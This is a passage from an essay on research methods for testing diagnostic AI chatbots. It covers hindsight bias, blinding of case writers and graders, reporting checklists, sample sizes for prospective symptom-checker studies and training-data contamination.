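*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* comes closest to covering evaluator hindsight. One item, already in EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* for diagnostic tests in general, covers who had the reference results. For a chatbot, the people who run the test should include the operator, but the item doesn't clearly extend to someone who wrote the vignette months earlier. Another STARD-AI item covers who annotated the data and whether they did so in the same clinical context or afterwards. Authors could use it to disclose that a vignette's writer knew the diagnosis, though it doesn't mention vignettes.

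None of the three reporting guidelines would prevent hindsight, because authors can comply by disclosing that everyone knew the answers. Gallifant and colleagues state that TRIPOD-LLM doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. Disclosure would still help readers if authors followed the guidelines, but in at least one field few do. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies of chatbots. Only one of them referred to a guideline for language-model research, and none reported its prompts in full.

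Authors should state whether each person who chose, wrote, entered or graded a case knew the reference answer at the time. Adding this one item would supply most of the missing information.

### The cost of the strictest design

Even a perfectly blinded test on written cases doesn't show how people would use a tool at home. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues regard vignette studies as "bench testing", useful for developing a product but not for confirming its accuracy. They recommend recruiting people in advance and asking them to record every episode of symptoms, including those for which they never see a doctor. Researchers then follow up each episode, and a panel of clinicians later uses the course of the illness and any treatment to decide on the diagnosis and what care would have been appropriate.

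When participants type in their symptoms, nobody knows the diagnosis yet, so hindsight can't affect what they write. But such a study needs many episodes of illness. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues divide illnesses into four groups, from those that pass without specific treatment to life-threatening emergencies. They assume that a symptom checker classifies 90% of each group correctly. Estimating that figure to within 5 percentage points takes 310 episodes per group. Emergencies make up 0.5% of episodes, so collecting 310 of them requires 310 / 0.005 = 62,000 episodes in total.

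Testing triage alone would require that many, and checking individual diagnoses would require many more. Two earlier studies recruited 3,812 and 4,456 people from the general population, but each checked the diagnosis or the need for care for fewer than 200 of them, and 200 episodes would contain about one emergency.

Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues accept that a funder might doubt whether such a study is worthwhile. Existing symptom checkers recommend professional care in about 85% of episodes. If 20% of episodes need that care and a symptom checker recognizes 90% of those, it can correctly reassure only 16% of the people who don't need it. A language model that sends fewer people to the doctor could do better, which would make the study easier to justify.

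The panel reintroduces hindsight when it decides what care would have been appropriate, because its members know how each illness ended. Instead, one panel could use the follow-up to settle the diagnosis, and another could judge the urgency using only what the person knew on the day.

### A version for a small team

Until the size of score inflation is known, a small team unsure whether blinding is worth the effort has reason to start with the easiest safeguards. Forensic scientists debated a similar question about DNA evidence. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2009), in *Authors' Response*, agreed that the field needed research on how far examiners' expectations affected their interpretations, but thought it would be "foolish to assume" in the meantime that there was no problem.

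Three people could run a useful test on 100 cases. The first, the custodian, takes the 100 most recent patients who meet a written inclusion rule, copies the earliest note in each file in full, and keeps the diagnoses. The custodian knows how each case ended, but this matters less because copying the whole note leaves no choice about what to include. A second person, who does not know the diagnoses, removes names and runs a script that sends each note to the model once, with a prompt developed on other cases. A third person grades the model's answers, mixed with answers from doctors who read the same notes and used the same format.

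The team should write down beforehand who receives which information and when. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from the forensic statistics research center CSAFE, describes a tool that helps laboratories apply LSU-E to their casework. A one-page form would probably be enough for a small AI test.

With 100 cases, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that solves 40% of cases from one that solves 70%, but not to detect a few points of score inflation.

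Generating cases by computer would be cheaper still, but it can make a test circular. Löwe and Löwe (2026), in *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation*, tested a program for pet owners on simulated conversations about roughly 550 diseases each in dogs and cats. The program found the right disease every time when the simulated owners gave ideal answers. Those answers came from the same table of diseases and symptoms that the program used, so the result shows that the program is consistent with its table. They present the test as a preliminary check and plan clinical and user studies.

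### What blinding cannot fix

Blinding doesn't remove training-data contamination, which can be impossible to rule out. Rose and colleagues say they can't know whether ChatGPT's training data included the reviews they use as the standard. The best protection is to test the model on patients who arrive after its training data ends, provided it can't search for their cases online.

Blinding cannot correct a wrong reference diagnosis. If 5 of 100 patients have the wrong diagnosis in their files, a model that diagnoses everyone correctly will score 95%, while one that makes the same mistakes as the doctors could score 100%.

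Blind operators may also work out the diagnosis, especially if they are doctors. Using a computer script instead of an operator avoids this. If the test needs a person, the operator can write down a guess after each case, before learning the answer. If operators guess right in 30 of 100 cases, the evaluators can report the model's accuracy on the other 70 separately. Those will probably be harder cases, so a lower score on them wouldn't show that the operators had been giving hints.
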